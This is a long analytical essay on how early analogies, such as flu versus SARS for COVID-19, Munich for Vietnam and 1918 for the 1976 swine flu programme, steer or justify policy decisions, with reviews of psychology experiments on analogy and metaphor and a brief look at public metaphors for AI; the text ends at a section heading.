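# How early analogies shaped responses to pandemics, ozone loss and biotechnology, and what that means for AI governance

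## What an analogy does in policy, and how to tell whether it steered a decision

Officials who face a new hazard usually have to act while knowing little about it. They often reason by analogy, judging the hazard by comparing it with something they already know. Governments did this with new diseases, the thinning of the ozone layer and genetic engineering, and they are doing it now with artificial intelligence. *AI is Like…*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a weapon, a pollutant and the new electricity. Analogies are attractive in a crisis because they save time. *The Role of Analogies in Crisis Decision Making*, an encyclopedia article, describes them as devices that cut short the search for information, usually with good enough results. But people who draw an analogy often underestimate how much the present crisis differs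 from the earlier one.

Early in 2020, for example, an official could compare COVID-19 with seasonal influenza or with SARS, a coronavirus disease that broke out in 2002 and had disappeared by 2004. An official who thought of flu would first prepare hospitals, protect the old and the frail and look to a vaccine, because no health service tries to stop seasonal flu from spreading. An official who thought of SARS would first find every patient, trace everyone the patient had met and keep those people apart from others, because strict public health measures of that sort ended the earlier outbreak. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), made the same distinction on 3 March in the *World Health Organization Opening Statement on COVID-19* (2020). He said that containing seasonal flu is "just not possible" and that nobody traces contacts for it, but that countries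 could contain COVID-19 and should trace contacts.

### The parts of an analogy

The *source case* is the familiar thing, here influenza or SARS, and the *target* is the new hazard, COVID-19. The *mapping* is the list of features that people think the two share. SARS and COVID-19, for example, are both caused by coronaviruses, attack the lungs and spread from person to person.

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) studied how American leaders reasoned their way into the Vietnam War. In *Analogies at War*, he writes the basic step of an analogy as a proportion, AX : BX :: AY : BY. Events A and B share characteristic X, and A also had characteristic Y, so B will have Y too. For example, A could be SARS and B COVID-19, with X being "a coronavirus that causes pneumonia" and Y "health services can stop it by isolating the sick". An official using this analogy knows the first three terms,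 but BY, the one they need, is a guess. It is a *carried-over inference*, a belief about the target (COVID-19) that rests on the source case (SARS) and not on evidence about the target.

A prediction based on an analogy is only as good as the connection between the features two cases share and the outcome being predicted. COVID-19 looked a good deal like flu. Among 55,924 confirmed cases in China, WHO (2020) reported fever in 88 per cent and a dry cough in 68 per cent. This is *surface similarity*, a likeness in visible features such as name, symptoms or setting, and it doesn't show whether isolation will work. *Structural similarity* is likeness in the causal relations that produce the harm or make a remedy work. Whether isolation works depends on when patients infect others. Isolating the sick breaks the chain of infection if patients infect others only once they are ill, but if they do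 so earlier, isolation comes too late to prevent those infections.

Ghebreyesus thought, based on early Chinese data, that people without symptoms were driving the spread of flu but not of COVID-19. Later research contradicted this, finding that people often passed on the virus before they felt ill. In this respect COVID-19 resembled flu more than SARS, although SARS was its close genetic relative. A difference between two cases that invalidates an inference carried from one to the other is a *disanalogy*. A disanalogy can invalidate one inference without affecting a related one. The difference from SARS invalidated the belief that isolating the sick would be enough, but not the belief that health workers could slow the disease by tracing contacts and quarantining them before symptoms appeared.

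A *frame* is a way of describing a problem that draws attention to some causes, harms and remedies but not others. For example, calling COVID-19 "a bad flu" brings to mind hospital beds and vaccines but not contact tracers, even if the speaker draws no explicit inference.

WHO could not avoid comparing COVID-19 with other diseases, but it could say which likenesses it relied on and which it rejected. It came close to rejecting comparison in February 2020, when it wrote in the report of its joint mission with China, "It is not SARS and it is not influenza." The mission's experts argued that planners who built strategies only on well-known pathogens risked missing measures that would slow the virus. But they made that case by comparison, noting that children seemed to transmit COVID-19 less than they transmit flu and that the clinical picture differed from that of SARS. Ghebreyesus, after listing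 four differences from flu, told countries to adapt the systems they had built for detecting flu.

### Metaphor and precedent

The Institute for Law & AI uses a definition of metaphor as an implied comparison between unlike things that have something in common. An analogy adds a predictive or explanatory effect. "The war on the virus" is a metaphor because people don't use it to predict what the virus will do, whereas "This will die out as SARS did" is an analogy because it makes a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

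A precedent is an earlier decision that people treat as a reason to decide the same way again. A health ministry that uses its flu plan because it used that plan last time is following a precedent, whether or not anyone there thinks the two viruses behave alike. A precedent may bind a judge in court, but in a ministry it mostly spares officials an argument. The Institute similarly says that in law, extending an existing rule by analogy often takes less effort than reopening a dispute about first principles.

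People don't keep metaphors, analogies and precedents separate in their thinking. The Institute cites work in cognitive science suggesting that people process metaphors and analogies in similar ways. According to *Metaphor and Analogy* (Berger, 2021), an article on legal persuasion, a fresh metaphor prompts an active comparison, much as an analogy does, and may let people see information they already had in a new way. A worn metaphor, such as "It's just the flu", serves as a ready-made category into which people put new information without thinking. A precedent can also become a ready-made category, one that comes with a set response. In each case people fill gaps in their knowledge of the new thing with what they know about the old one, so an investigator who wants to explain a decision has to ask which beliefs people carried over, whichever form the comparison took.

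### What decision-makers get from an analogy

On 21 July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers to discuss sending 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. One adviser, George Ball, opposed it. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador in Saigon, lost patience and asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" At Munich in 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had accepted Hitler's demand for part of Czechoslovakia, and war followed a year later.

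Khong uses the remark to illustrate the proportion, and it also shows how many questions a single comparison can settle. The comparison defined the problem as aggression by an expanding power, set the stakes at a world war, and suggested fighting now. It also implied that fighting would succeed, since on this reading firmness in 1938 would have stopped Hitler, and it carried the moral judgement that giving in was shameful. In *Beware of Munich*, an essay about American policy towards China, Khong (2021) lists the same five functions and points out that the prediction rests on an event that never happened, so nobody knows what Hitler would have done had Britain stood firm.

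The full scheme in the book has a sixth job, warning of dangers. The first three jobs (problem, stakes, options) are a diagnosis; the other three test the proposed remedy by asking whether it will succeed, whether it is right and what could go wrong. Applied to the outbreak of 2020, the scheme comes out roughly like this:

| Question for the official | "It is like seasonal flu" | "It is like SARS" |
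|---|---|---|
| What kind of problem is it? | A wave of illness that will pass through the population | Chains of infection that health workers can find and cut |
| What is at stake? | Heavy pressure on hospitals for a season | Many deaths, and worldwide spread if the chains escape |
| What are the options? | Vaccinate, treat, shield the vulnerable | Test, trace, isolate, quarantine |
| Will they work? | Treatment will help; containment will fail | Containment will work, as it did in 2003 |
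| What is right? | To spare healthy people from restrictions | To restrict some people for the safety of the rest |
| What could go wrong? | Needless disruption | Acting too late |

An analogy supplies all the answers at once, which causes much of the trouble. An official may have decent evidence for one row and adopt the other five without noticing. The left-hand column even includes a remedy that did not exist for COVID-19. As Ghebreyesus pointed out, seasonal flu had vaccines and drugs, but COVID-19 had neither a vaccine nor a specific treatment. The answers are also hard to correct. Drawing on psychology, Khong argues in *Analogies at War* that people who have an analogy in mind favour new information that fits it and discount what doesn't.

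### Steering and justifying

All this assumes the comparison came before the choice, but it may often have come after, since leaders also cite analogies to defend what they have already decided. A speech full of history is therefore poor evidence of how anyone reasoned. An analogy *steered* a decision if the decision-maker would have chosen differently without it, and merely *justified* the decision if they had already chosen on other grounds.

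Whether an analogy steered a decision or only justified it affects what could change that decision. Suppose a health minister says contact tracing is pointless because COVID-19 is like flu. If the minister believes this, an epidemiologist might change the policy by explaining how the two diseases differ. If the real reason is that laboratories have run out of test kits, that explanation won't change the policy, but supplying more kits might.

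Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, argues that since the start of the "War on Terror" politicians have increasingly used analogies to justify policy on ideological grounds, and less to help them decide. One of his older examples shows how hard it is to tell the two uses apart. In 1956 Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, seized the Suez Canal, and the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower comparing the seizure with Hitler's early moves. Mumford treats the letter as persuasion, an attempt to make an unpopular war look like a good one. Khong thinks Eden meant it, and that seeing Nasser as another Hitler helped to convince him that Britain and France had to respond. The letter doesn't show which reading is right, because Eden would have written much the same thing whether he believed the comparison or merely found it useful. The two uses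 can also overlap, since an analogy that one leader offers as a justification can steer the leader who hears it.

*Another Munich crisis?*, a commentary in The Strategist on policymaking by analogy, argues that people who use historical analogies are typically motivated reasoners already. If so, a policymaker's sincere belief in an analogy is weak evidence that it steered the decision. A hawk may sincerely see one crisis after another as a repeat of Munich, and the hawkishness would then explain both the analogy and the decision to go to war. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving different analogies to different groups and comparing their opinions, but a real cabinet decision can't be repeated with a different analogy.

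### Three kinds of evidence

The simplest way to check whether an analogy influenced a decision is to look for it in records from before the decision, preferably ones that nobody wrote for an audience. While he was weighing a massive intervention in Vietnam, Johnson wrote a note to himself that Khong quotes: "To give in = another Munich." That note is better evidence than speeches or a memoir, whose author knows how the story ended. It is also better evidence than Lodge's outburst, because Lodge was trying to win an argument in a room full of people. Khong also tabulated the Vietnam analogies that officials used most often between 1950 and 1966, separating public from private use. This helps because an analogy that officials used only in public probably didn't shape their decisions. But even early private use shows only that the decision-maker had the analogy in mind, and the decision might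 have been the same without it.

An analogy can be said to have steered a decision only if it explains the option chosen better than interests or budgets do. Washington's policy of containment, which aimed to stop communism from spreading, helps explain why the United States fought in Vietnam, but it is much less helpful in explaining why Johnson fought the way he did. He chose gradually increasing air attacks and 100,000 troops over harsher options, such as massive continuous bombing and a call-up of the reserves, and milder ones, such as withdrawal. Khong argues that containment alone would have favoured something harsher, and that the analogy with the Korean War explains the difference. American intervention had saved South Korea, but China had joined the war after American forces pushed north towards its border. Officials with Korea in mind would expect force to work but would also fear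 using too much of it.

This test is the best answer to the claim that analogies only justify decisions made for other reasons, but it works only if the right rival explanations are considered. For example, a president might decide not to call up the reserves because of concern about voters, without thinking about Korea. The test also can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same choice. The minister without test kits would forgo contact tracing either because of the flu analogy or because there were no kits, so the decision isn't evidence for either explanation.

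The remaining check is whether people who had the same facts but held a different analogy chose differently. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, rejected Eden's picture of Nasser. They worried more about British and French imperial pretensions and pressed both countries to withdraw from Egypt. The contrast is striking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the analogy, because the United States also had different interests in the canal. Comparing two advisers to the same government is a better test than comparing two governments.

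Comparisons between countries in 2020 have the same weakness on a larger scale. *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors*, a review of how world regions first reacted to COVID-19, finds that most of the East and Southeast Asian countries that SARS had struck in 2003 took early precautions, while European and North American countries with only a few SARS cases did not. We would expect this if memories of SARS steered policy. But *COVID-19 in Germany and China* lists that experience as only one of several likely reasons for the gap between East and West. Another is how countries managed cases. China and its neighbours isolated mild cases in hospitals or public buildings, while Western countries sent them home, often without proper monitoring. Canada also does not fit the pattern, since it went through two large waves of SARS in 2003 and still reacted slowly in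 2020.

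## How analogies are chosen, and how much they change opinions

A past event can influence a decision only if someone thinks of it. According to the psychologists Novick and Holyoak (1991), research on how people solve problems by analogy has focused on three processes: retrieving an earlier problem from memory, mapping its parts onto those of the new one, and learning something that can be used again. Their paper examines a further step, adapting the old solution to the new problem. The similarities that bring a past case to mind are often not the ones that make it a good guide for policy.

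### What makes a good match

The psychologist Dedre Gentner published the most influential account of mapping, structure-mapping theory, in 1983. She distinguishes a thing's attributes (the sun is hot and yellow) from the relations between things (the sun attracts the planets). People who use an analogy well carry over relations and drop attributes. A pupil who hears that an atom is like the solar system should conclude that electrons circle the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow.

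When people draw an analogy, they prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system, especially one of cause and effect. Gentner calls this the systematicity principle. For example, the sun is heavier than a planet and attracts it, and together these facts help explain why the planet orbits the sun. The sun is also hotter than the planet, but that has no bearing on the orbit, so people leave it out of the comparison.

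Surface similarity consists mostly of shared attributes, and structural similarity consists of a shared system of relations. SARS and COVID-19 share the attribute of being caused by a coronavirus, but they differ in when people become infectious relative to when they fall ill, a relation that matters for isolation.

Gentner's theory explains what makes a match good once a person has both cases in mind. But the person must first think of the right earlier case, and the classic experiments suggest that people often fail to.

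### The general and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. One answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In the first two experiments, fewer than one student in ten found this solution without help.

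Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Roads run out from it like the spokes of a wheel, and all of them have mines that a large force would set off but a small group would not. The general splits the army into small groups, sends each along a different road and has them arrive together. Soldiers don't look much like rays, but cause and effect match almost step for step. (The match isn't perfect. The mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would themselves do the destroying.)

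In the fourth experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones and then, after a short break, tried the tumour problem. Twelve of them read a sentence suggesting that one of the stories might help, and 11 of the 12 (92 per cent) solved the problem. Of the 15 who got no hint, three solved it (20 per cent), and two of those three gave only partial answers and had not thought of using the stories. The two groups had remembered the fortress story equally well, but reading about the tumour didn't bring it to mind for most of the students without a hint.

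The gap was smaller when students read only the fortress story. In the fifth experiment, 7 of 17 students (41 per cent) solved the problem without a hint after reading the story, and another six solved it once they had the hint. These are small groups of undergraduates, but Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that students with the hint did significantly better. There is some evidence that people can make the connection unaided. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had left a problem unsolved sometimes picked up on a useful cue they met later. In a similar test, however, Gick and Holyoak saw no benefit from giving the story to students who had already started on the tumour problem.

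People have much less difficulty when the old problem resembles the new one. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that beginners in statistics or programming often use earlier examples from the same subject as guides, but that people are much less likely to transfer a solution unprompted between problems that come from different fields and look different. This may be because, as Novick and Holyoak describe retrieval, the features people take in while reading a new problem act as cues to memory.

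People first notice the visible features of a new hazard. In January 2020 a health official could know that the new disease was a pneumonia, that a coronavirus caused it and that it had appeared in China, all of which were reminders of SARS. The official couldn't yet know when patients became infectious. To choose a source case by its structure, the official would have needed the facts that they hoped to learn from it.

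A poor match can also produce a bad remedy. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students had to invent their own plan for the general before they saw the tumour problem. Twenty-four of them proposed sending small groups down a single road, one after another. Ten of those 24 (42 per cent) then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21 students (14 per cent). Sending groups in turn might work for the general, but spreading out the rays fails for the doctor because they still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. This is a small-scale example of remedy transfer. However, the students had been told to write down every idea, so some may not have believed in this one.

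### Which memories are within reach

Officials can draw analogies from anything they remember, which depends on their age and experience, whereas students in laboratory studies choose among stories they have just read. Mumford, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, lists three sources that politicians favour: events they experienced themselves, events that marked their generation as it came of age, and the last war. He adds events so notorious that every generation knows them, such as Munich.

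Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) review research with similar findings in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*. People give too much weight to recent and vivid events and tend to dwell on failures more than successes. Leaders are especially likely to cite events they governed through. The historian Ernest May concluded in 1973 that policymakers tend to use the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it fits. People can also draw on a vivid event decades later, as American health officials did in 1976 with the influenza pandemic of 1918.

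Knowing which event someone will remember doesn't tell us what they will conclude from it. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush was frustrated that everyone around him was thinking about the Gulf War of 1991, America's last big war. Bush was thinking about Vietnam, and so were Colin Powell, the secretary of state, and Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, whose account Mumford uses. Bush feared the public would turn away from the White House as it had in the Vietnam years. Powell worried that the war on terror had no coherent strategy. Rumsfeld wanted the bombing to continue without a break, because pauses "smacked of Vietnam".

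Professional training also narrows the choice of analogy. Lawyers learn to solve a new problem by finding an existing principle that covers it, and the Institute for Law & AI cites an argument that they are also more comfortable with the law as it stands. Analogies can in turn influence which professions take an interest. According to the Institute, the analogy between software code and legal text encouraged legal scholars to study what code does in society, not just how it works.

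Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, retell a case in which a serial rapist attacked 11 girls over 15 months. The police had information that could have prevented some of the attacks if they had shared it with the community, but they kept it secret to set traps. Kelling, the criminal justice scholar who described the case, blamed the idea that police work is a hunt. He may be right, but the police might have set traps without any metaphor, because a police force also has detectives, patrols and a record of arrests to keep up.

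Existing plans and budgets also influence which analogy an organisation chooses. A ministry that compares a new disease with influenza can use its influenza plan, stockpiles and staff, whereas an unfamiliar comparison may mean asking for a new budget. The Institute makes a similar point about international law, where treaties take so long to renegotiate that many governments may prefer to apply existing rules to cyberwar. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often organisations choose a convenient analogy over a closer one.

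Advocates work in the opposite direction. They start from the conclusion they want and look for a comparison that supports it. In Mumford's account, supporters of the Iraq War compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler, and opponents compared the war with Vietnam. Lawyers do this openly. Artists who sued the makers of AI image generators called the systems "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their pictures, which makes them sound like they infringe copyright. Critics of that description compared the systems to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which sounds legal.

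### Beast or virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested this with a short report about crime in Addison, a fictional American city. Half of the 485 students in their first experiment read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and the other half read that it was "a virus infecting" the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. They then asked what Addison should do and sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and jails, and social reform, such as better schools and less poverty. In four more experiments, with participants recruited online, they varied the wording and the task.

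| What participants read and did | Chose enforcement ("beast") | Chose enforcement ("virus") |
|---|---|---|
| Several beast or virus phrases; proposed a solution | 74% | 56% |
| One word, in the first sentence; proposed a solution | 71% | 54% |
| No metaphor, but gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" beforehand; proposed a solution | 64% | 65% |
| One word, in the first sentence; chose an issue to investigate | 40% | 22% |
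| One word, in the last sentence; chose an issue to investigate | 31% | 36% |

Merely thinking about the word "beast" made no difference. The word had to describe crime, and it had to come early. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that people use the metaphor to interpret what they read next, so it comes too late in the last sentence. The fourth row may matter most for policy, because those participants were choosing what to find out. If people look for information that suits the metaphor, they will accumulate evidence for the view it gave them.

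Only 3 per cent of participants in the first experiment named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report. Most pointed to the crime figures, which were identical for both groups. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) reported a second set of experiments, which found an effect even on people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read. If officials are similarly unaware of a metaphor's influence, asking them afterwards what influenced a decision won't reveal much.

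Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that these experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether "beast" increased support for enforcement or "virus" reduced it. They added a version of the report that began "Crime is a problem". They also wrote versions without the text's other figurative phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened", which suit both a beast and a virus and might have contributed to the effect.

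They ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. In the two experiments that asked for opinions before and after, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whatever the wording. The first three experiments had about 250 participants each, too few to detect a small effect reliably, so the researchers ran the fourth with 1,026. In the fourth, 53 per cent of those who read "beast" made an enforcement measure their first choice, compared with 55 per cent for "virus" and 56 per cent for "problem".

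Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five measures differently. In 2011, people rated neighbourhood watch programmes at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). By 2014, the rating had dropped to 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted neighbourhood watch as reform, people who had read "beast" were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement, both in Steen and colleagues' fourth experiment and in a new experiment of their own. When they counted it as enforcement and combined the two sets of data, the effect reversed.

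The new classification had independent support because a separate group of people had rated the measures, but a result that reverses when one answer changes category is fragile. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's better evidence is a further experiment that left out neighbourhood watch and asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61 per cent of those who read "beast" and 53 per cent of those who read "virus", a difference that was only just statistically significant. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had written that the metaphor could divide people more than party did. In this experiment, 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between the metaphors.

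### Adding up the experiments

Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants to estimate how much metaphors matter. Each study had to compare a metaphorical message about politics with a non-metaphorical one. Steen and colleagues' four experiments met this requirement, but the disputed 2011 beast and virus study did not. Brugman and colleagues measured the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary).

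The average effect size (*d*) was 0.11. On a question that splits people evenly, that means about four more people in 100 take the side the metaphor favours. Studies that changed only the words, for example by describing politics with "battle" and "attack", averaged 0.04, or between one and two people in 100. Studies that changed the underlying idea, for example by covering an election as a contest of strategies (with or without military words), averaged 0.22, or about nine in 100. This larger figure is less relevant to policy analogies than it looks, because the researchers counted any frame with a metaphorical name as metaphorical. The category therefore includes much ordinary political journalism that nobody would call an analogy.

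Metaphors changed beliefs about the facts (0.29) more than attitudes (0.10), and had no clear effect on what people intended to do. This makes sense if comparisons mainly fill gaps in knowledge, as they would with a new hazard. The averages may be somewhat too high, because small studies tended to report larger effects and journal articles reported larger ones than dissertations and conference papers. But they may be too low for real politics. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, finds that the metaphors scholars collect from real political language are typically more negative and extreme than those in experiments.

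### When a president cites history

Unlike a single figure of speech such as "crime is a beast", a historical analogy such as Munich gives a leader a reason to offer, with a story and a known ending. Blair and colleagues tested historical analogies on 4,444 Americans in three survey experiments in 2023 and 2024. Each participant read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 and the president's decision. Everyone who read about the same crisis saw the same decision, but some read a version in which the president justified it with an analogy, and others read one in which the president gave no reason.

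In one scenario, China invades Taiwan and the president responds with force, citing Munich. In another, China builds a military base in Panama and the president orders a blockade, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis. In the second study, the president cites the Bosnian War to justify protecting the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. The same study includes a scenario where the president orders a limited strike during a nuclear crisis with Iran, citing Vietnam or the Philippine–American War as a warning against trying to overthrow Iran's government.

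On average, an analogy raised by 7.4 percentage points the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy. The two warnings in the Iran scenario had no significant effect. Blair and colleagues suggest this is because the warnings were arguments against regime change, not for the limited strike. If so, an analogy that rules out one option may do little to increase support for the option a leader prefers.

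The analogies also raised the share of people who expected the policy to succeed by 7.8 points, and the share who thought its benefits would outweigh its costs by 5.8. The largest effect was on the president's image, with positive views of qualities such as competence and knowledge of history rising by 14.2 points. A leader might therefore gain from citing history even if the comparison is poor.

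But the comparison group had heard no reason. In the third study, some participants read instead that experts in the Defense and State Departments had concluded that China was expansionist and would go on to seize more land. This worked about as well as the Munich analogy, and the researchers could not detect a difference. The analogy did work better than having the president reach the same conclusion by "gut" feeling. So the 7.4 points partly reflect the effect of giving a respectable reason, which need not be an analogy.

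Blair and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier evidence suggested analogies had little or no effect on opinion. In Chile, for example, comparing police brutality with repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it.

### The comparisons people make for themselves

In all these experiments the researchers supplied the comparison. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". It collected nearly 11,800 usable answers from a nationally representative sample between May 2023 and August 2024, and grouped most of them under 20 dominant metaphors. These included a tool, a brain, a god, a thief and a "synthesizer" that combines ideas as a chef combines ingredients.

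The researchers also used language models to score how human-like and how warm each answer made AI sound. Over the period, the scores for human-likeness rose by 34 per cent and those for warmth by 41 per cent. Together, the metaphors and scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI and slightly less of the variation in their willingness to use it. People who compared AI with a thief trusted it less.

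This shows that the public had no single source case for AI, and that its comparisons could shift noticeably in little more than a year. It doesn't show that the metaphors changed anyone's mind, since people who already distrust AI, perhaps because it threatens their work, are more likely to think of a thief in the first place.

### From the public to a few officials

Among the general public, encountering a comparison once seems to change the answers of one or two people in 100 when only the wording differs, and up to eight or nine when the comparison is a fuller frame or a leader's historical argument. Any other good reason would produce at least some of that larger effect. The gaps of 17 or 18 points in the first crime experiments look like outliers.

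None of these experiments tested officials making a real decision. Blair and colleagues expect their results to hold for officials, citing evidence that experiments on the public usually give similar results with political elites. That is a fair guess about how officials react to someone else's analogy in a survey. In office, though, they often come up with analogies themselves, from their own careers, and may use them for months. They also decide what to investigate. A minister who sees crime as a beast can ask for a report on policing, and most of the evidence at the next meeting will then be about policing. If officials search for information the way participants did in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's fourth experiment, a small initial effect could grow.

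But officials know more than survey participants and have colleagues who disagree with them. A health minister who says "flu" may have an adviser who says "SARS", and they can argue about which is closer. Most of the experiments gave each participant one comparison and nobody to dispute it.

The effect of an analogy also depends on the size of the group deciding. If it changes five minds in 100, it moves public opinion fairly predictably, by 5 percentage points. In a committee of ten, it will usually change nobody's mind, but if it persuades one person who is the chair or has the deciding vote, it changes the policy. An analogy with a small average effect can therefore make no difference to most decisions and still settle a few, and finding out which happened in a particular case requires the records of that decision.

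## From resemblance to decision: the 1976 US swine flu programme

In March 1976 President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American against a new strain of influenza that had killed only one person. Officials feared it because it resembled the virus they blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. The decision is unusually well documented because a new health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked two Harvard professors to reconstruct it in 1977. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) draws on official files and interviews with as many of the participants as the two could reach. The interviews are weaker evidence than the files because everyone knew by then that no pandemic had come.

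### Fort Dix

Early in 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One of them left his sickbed for a five-mile night march, collapsed and died. Laboratories found the Victoria strain, the ordinary flu of the time, in several of the sick men. But on 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that four men, including the one who had died, had a flu virus that normally infects pigs.

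By early March investigators had counted one death, thirteen sick men and, from blood tests, up to 500 recruits who had caught the virus. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, Krause (2006), who ran the federal institute for infectious disease research at the time, puts the infections at about 200 and describes the illness as mild apart from the deaths. Doctors searched the rest of New Jersey, other army camps and the rest of the country, and asked WHO about cases abroad, but found no other place where the virus was passing between people.

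CDC held a press conference on 19 February. Its spokesman left 1918 out of his prepared remarks but mentioned it in response to reporters' questions. The *New York Times* reported on its front page that the virus of 1918 "may have returned", and NBC showed old photographs of people in masks. CDC officials later complained that the press had harped on 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg answer that there was hardly any news to report without the comparison.

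### What the resemblance could show

The Fort Dix virus resembled the 1918 virus in its antigens, the surface proteins that the immune system learns to recognise. The evidence for this resemblance was indirect because, according to Krause, scientists had inferred what the 1918 virus was like partly from antibodies in survivors' blood.

Similar antigens are good evidence about immunity. People who had caught swine-type flu when it last circulated in humans, in the 1920s, might still have had some protection in 1976, but almost nobody under 50 would have. The similarity in antigens is structural, because antibodies help stop a virus from spreading.

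Antigens don't show how deadly a virus is, and in 1976 no laboratory test could. In Khong's terms, the 1918 virus (A) and the Fort Dix virus (B) shared a type of antigen (X), and the 1918 virus had also killed on a vast scale (Y). The conclusion that the Fort Dix virus might do the same (Y) was inferred from the analogy. But experts believed that a swine-type virus had remained the main cause of human flu for a decade after the First World War, and the illness was mild by the 1920s, so the same antigens had been present in both a catastrophe and ordinary flu.

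The direct evidence about severity was thin. One man had died among thirteen known cases, but there had been 500 infections, which put the death rate at 0.2 per cent, and he had been marching while ill. Many victims in 1918 had died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors in 1976 could treat with antibiotics.

### Why experts expected a pandemic

Officials also worried because many experts thought that flu pandemics came in cycles. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's most respected flu specialists, wrote in the *New York Times* that week that pandemics had arrived every eleven years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and urged the country to prepare for the next one. He admitted that this reading, which rested on only two intervals, was "perhaps simplistic".

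A related theory held that flu viruses had a limited number of forms and that each returned once enough people without immunity had been born. The 1957 pandemic seemed to resemble the one in 1889, and the 1968 pandemic the one in 1898. Swine flu had been absent for about 50 years, so it seemed plausible that it would return next, although the two doctors who proposed the theory had expected it between 1985 and 1991. Leading experts also assumed that a pandemic would follow any major change in the virus's antigens, as one had in 1957 and 1968. All these ideas were about whether the virus would spread, and none gave a reason to think it would be as deadly as the 1918 virus.

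Officials also wanted to distribute vaccine better than they had in the two recent pandemics. Most Americans had not received it in time, and in 1957 some of it had gone to the black market. Federal health officials had been holding workshops on how to improve since 1971. The Fort Dix virus appeared near the end of a flu season, which left about six months to prepare for the next. But manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and had nearly finished the year's production. David Sencer, then CDC's director, and Donald Millar, who ran the vaccination programme there, recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that if the companies slaughtered their roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not resume production for months.

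### The meeting of 10 March

On 10 March Sencer chaired a meeting of CDC's outside advisers on vaccination. They agreed that a pandemic was possible, and Kilbourne thought it very likely. Most of the others later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance somewhere between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody gave a figure at the meeting. Hindsight may have lowered some of these estimates. Even so, advisers whose estimates may have differed by a factor of ten did not learn that they disagreed, so they could not discuss why.

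The 1918 pandemic influenced whom the advisers wanted to vaccinate, although nobody expected an exact repeat and few expected the virus to be very severe. Flu vaccine normally went to the old and the chronically ill, about 40 million people. The advisers wanted to include everyone, partly because evidence about the new virus showed that people under 50 had no antibodies to it, and partly by analogy with 1918, when so many young adults had died.

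Reuel Stallones, the dean of a public health school in Texas, summed up the mood. He argued that a new strain was passing between people, that a pandemic had followed every earlier new strain, and that there was now, for the first time, enough time to vaccinate everyone. "If we believe in preventive medicine," he said, "we have no choice."

Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, was more cautious. He thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies. According to a reporter who was there, he asked at what point in the preparations and the course of the disease the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered him, and he spoke so mildly that other members only vaguely remembered something about "stockpiling". He was asking for a *stopping rule*, which specifies in advance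 what evidence would change or end a policy. The same question can be asked about almost any policy that rests on an analogy.

Sencer did not press the point. His staff had discussed stockpiling the day before and rejected it, because air travellers could carry flu across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate, and the vaccine took two weeks to work. Officials also worried about blame, and one warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Those at the meeting agreed to make the vaccine and plan how to give it, but left open whether to give it if the virus did not reappear.

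### From "related to" to "this virus"

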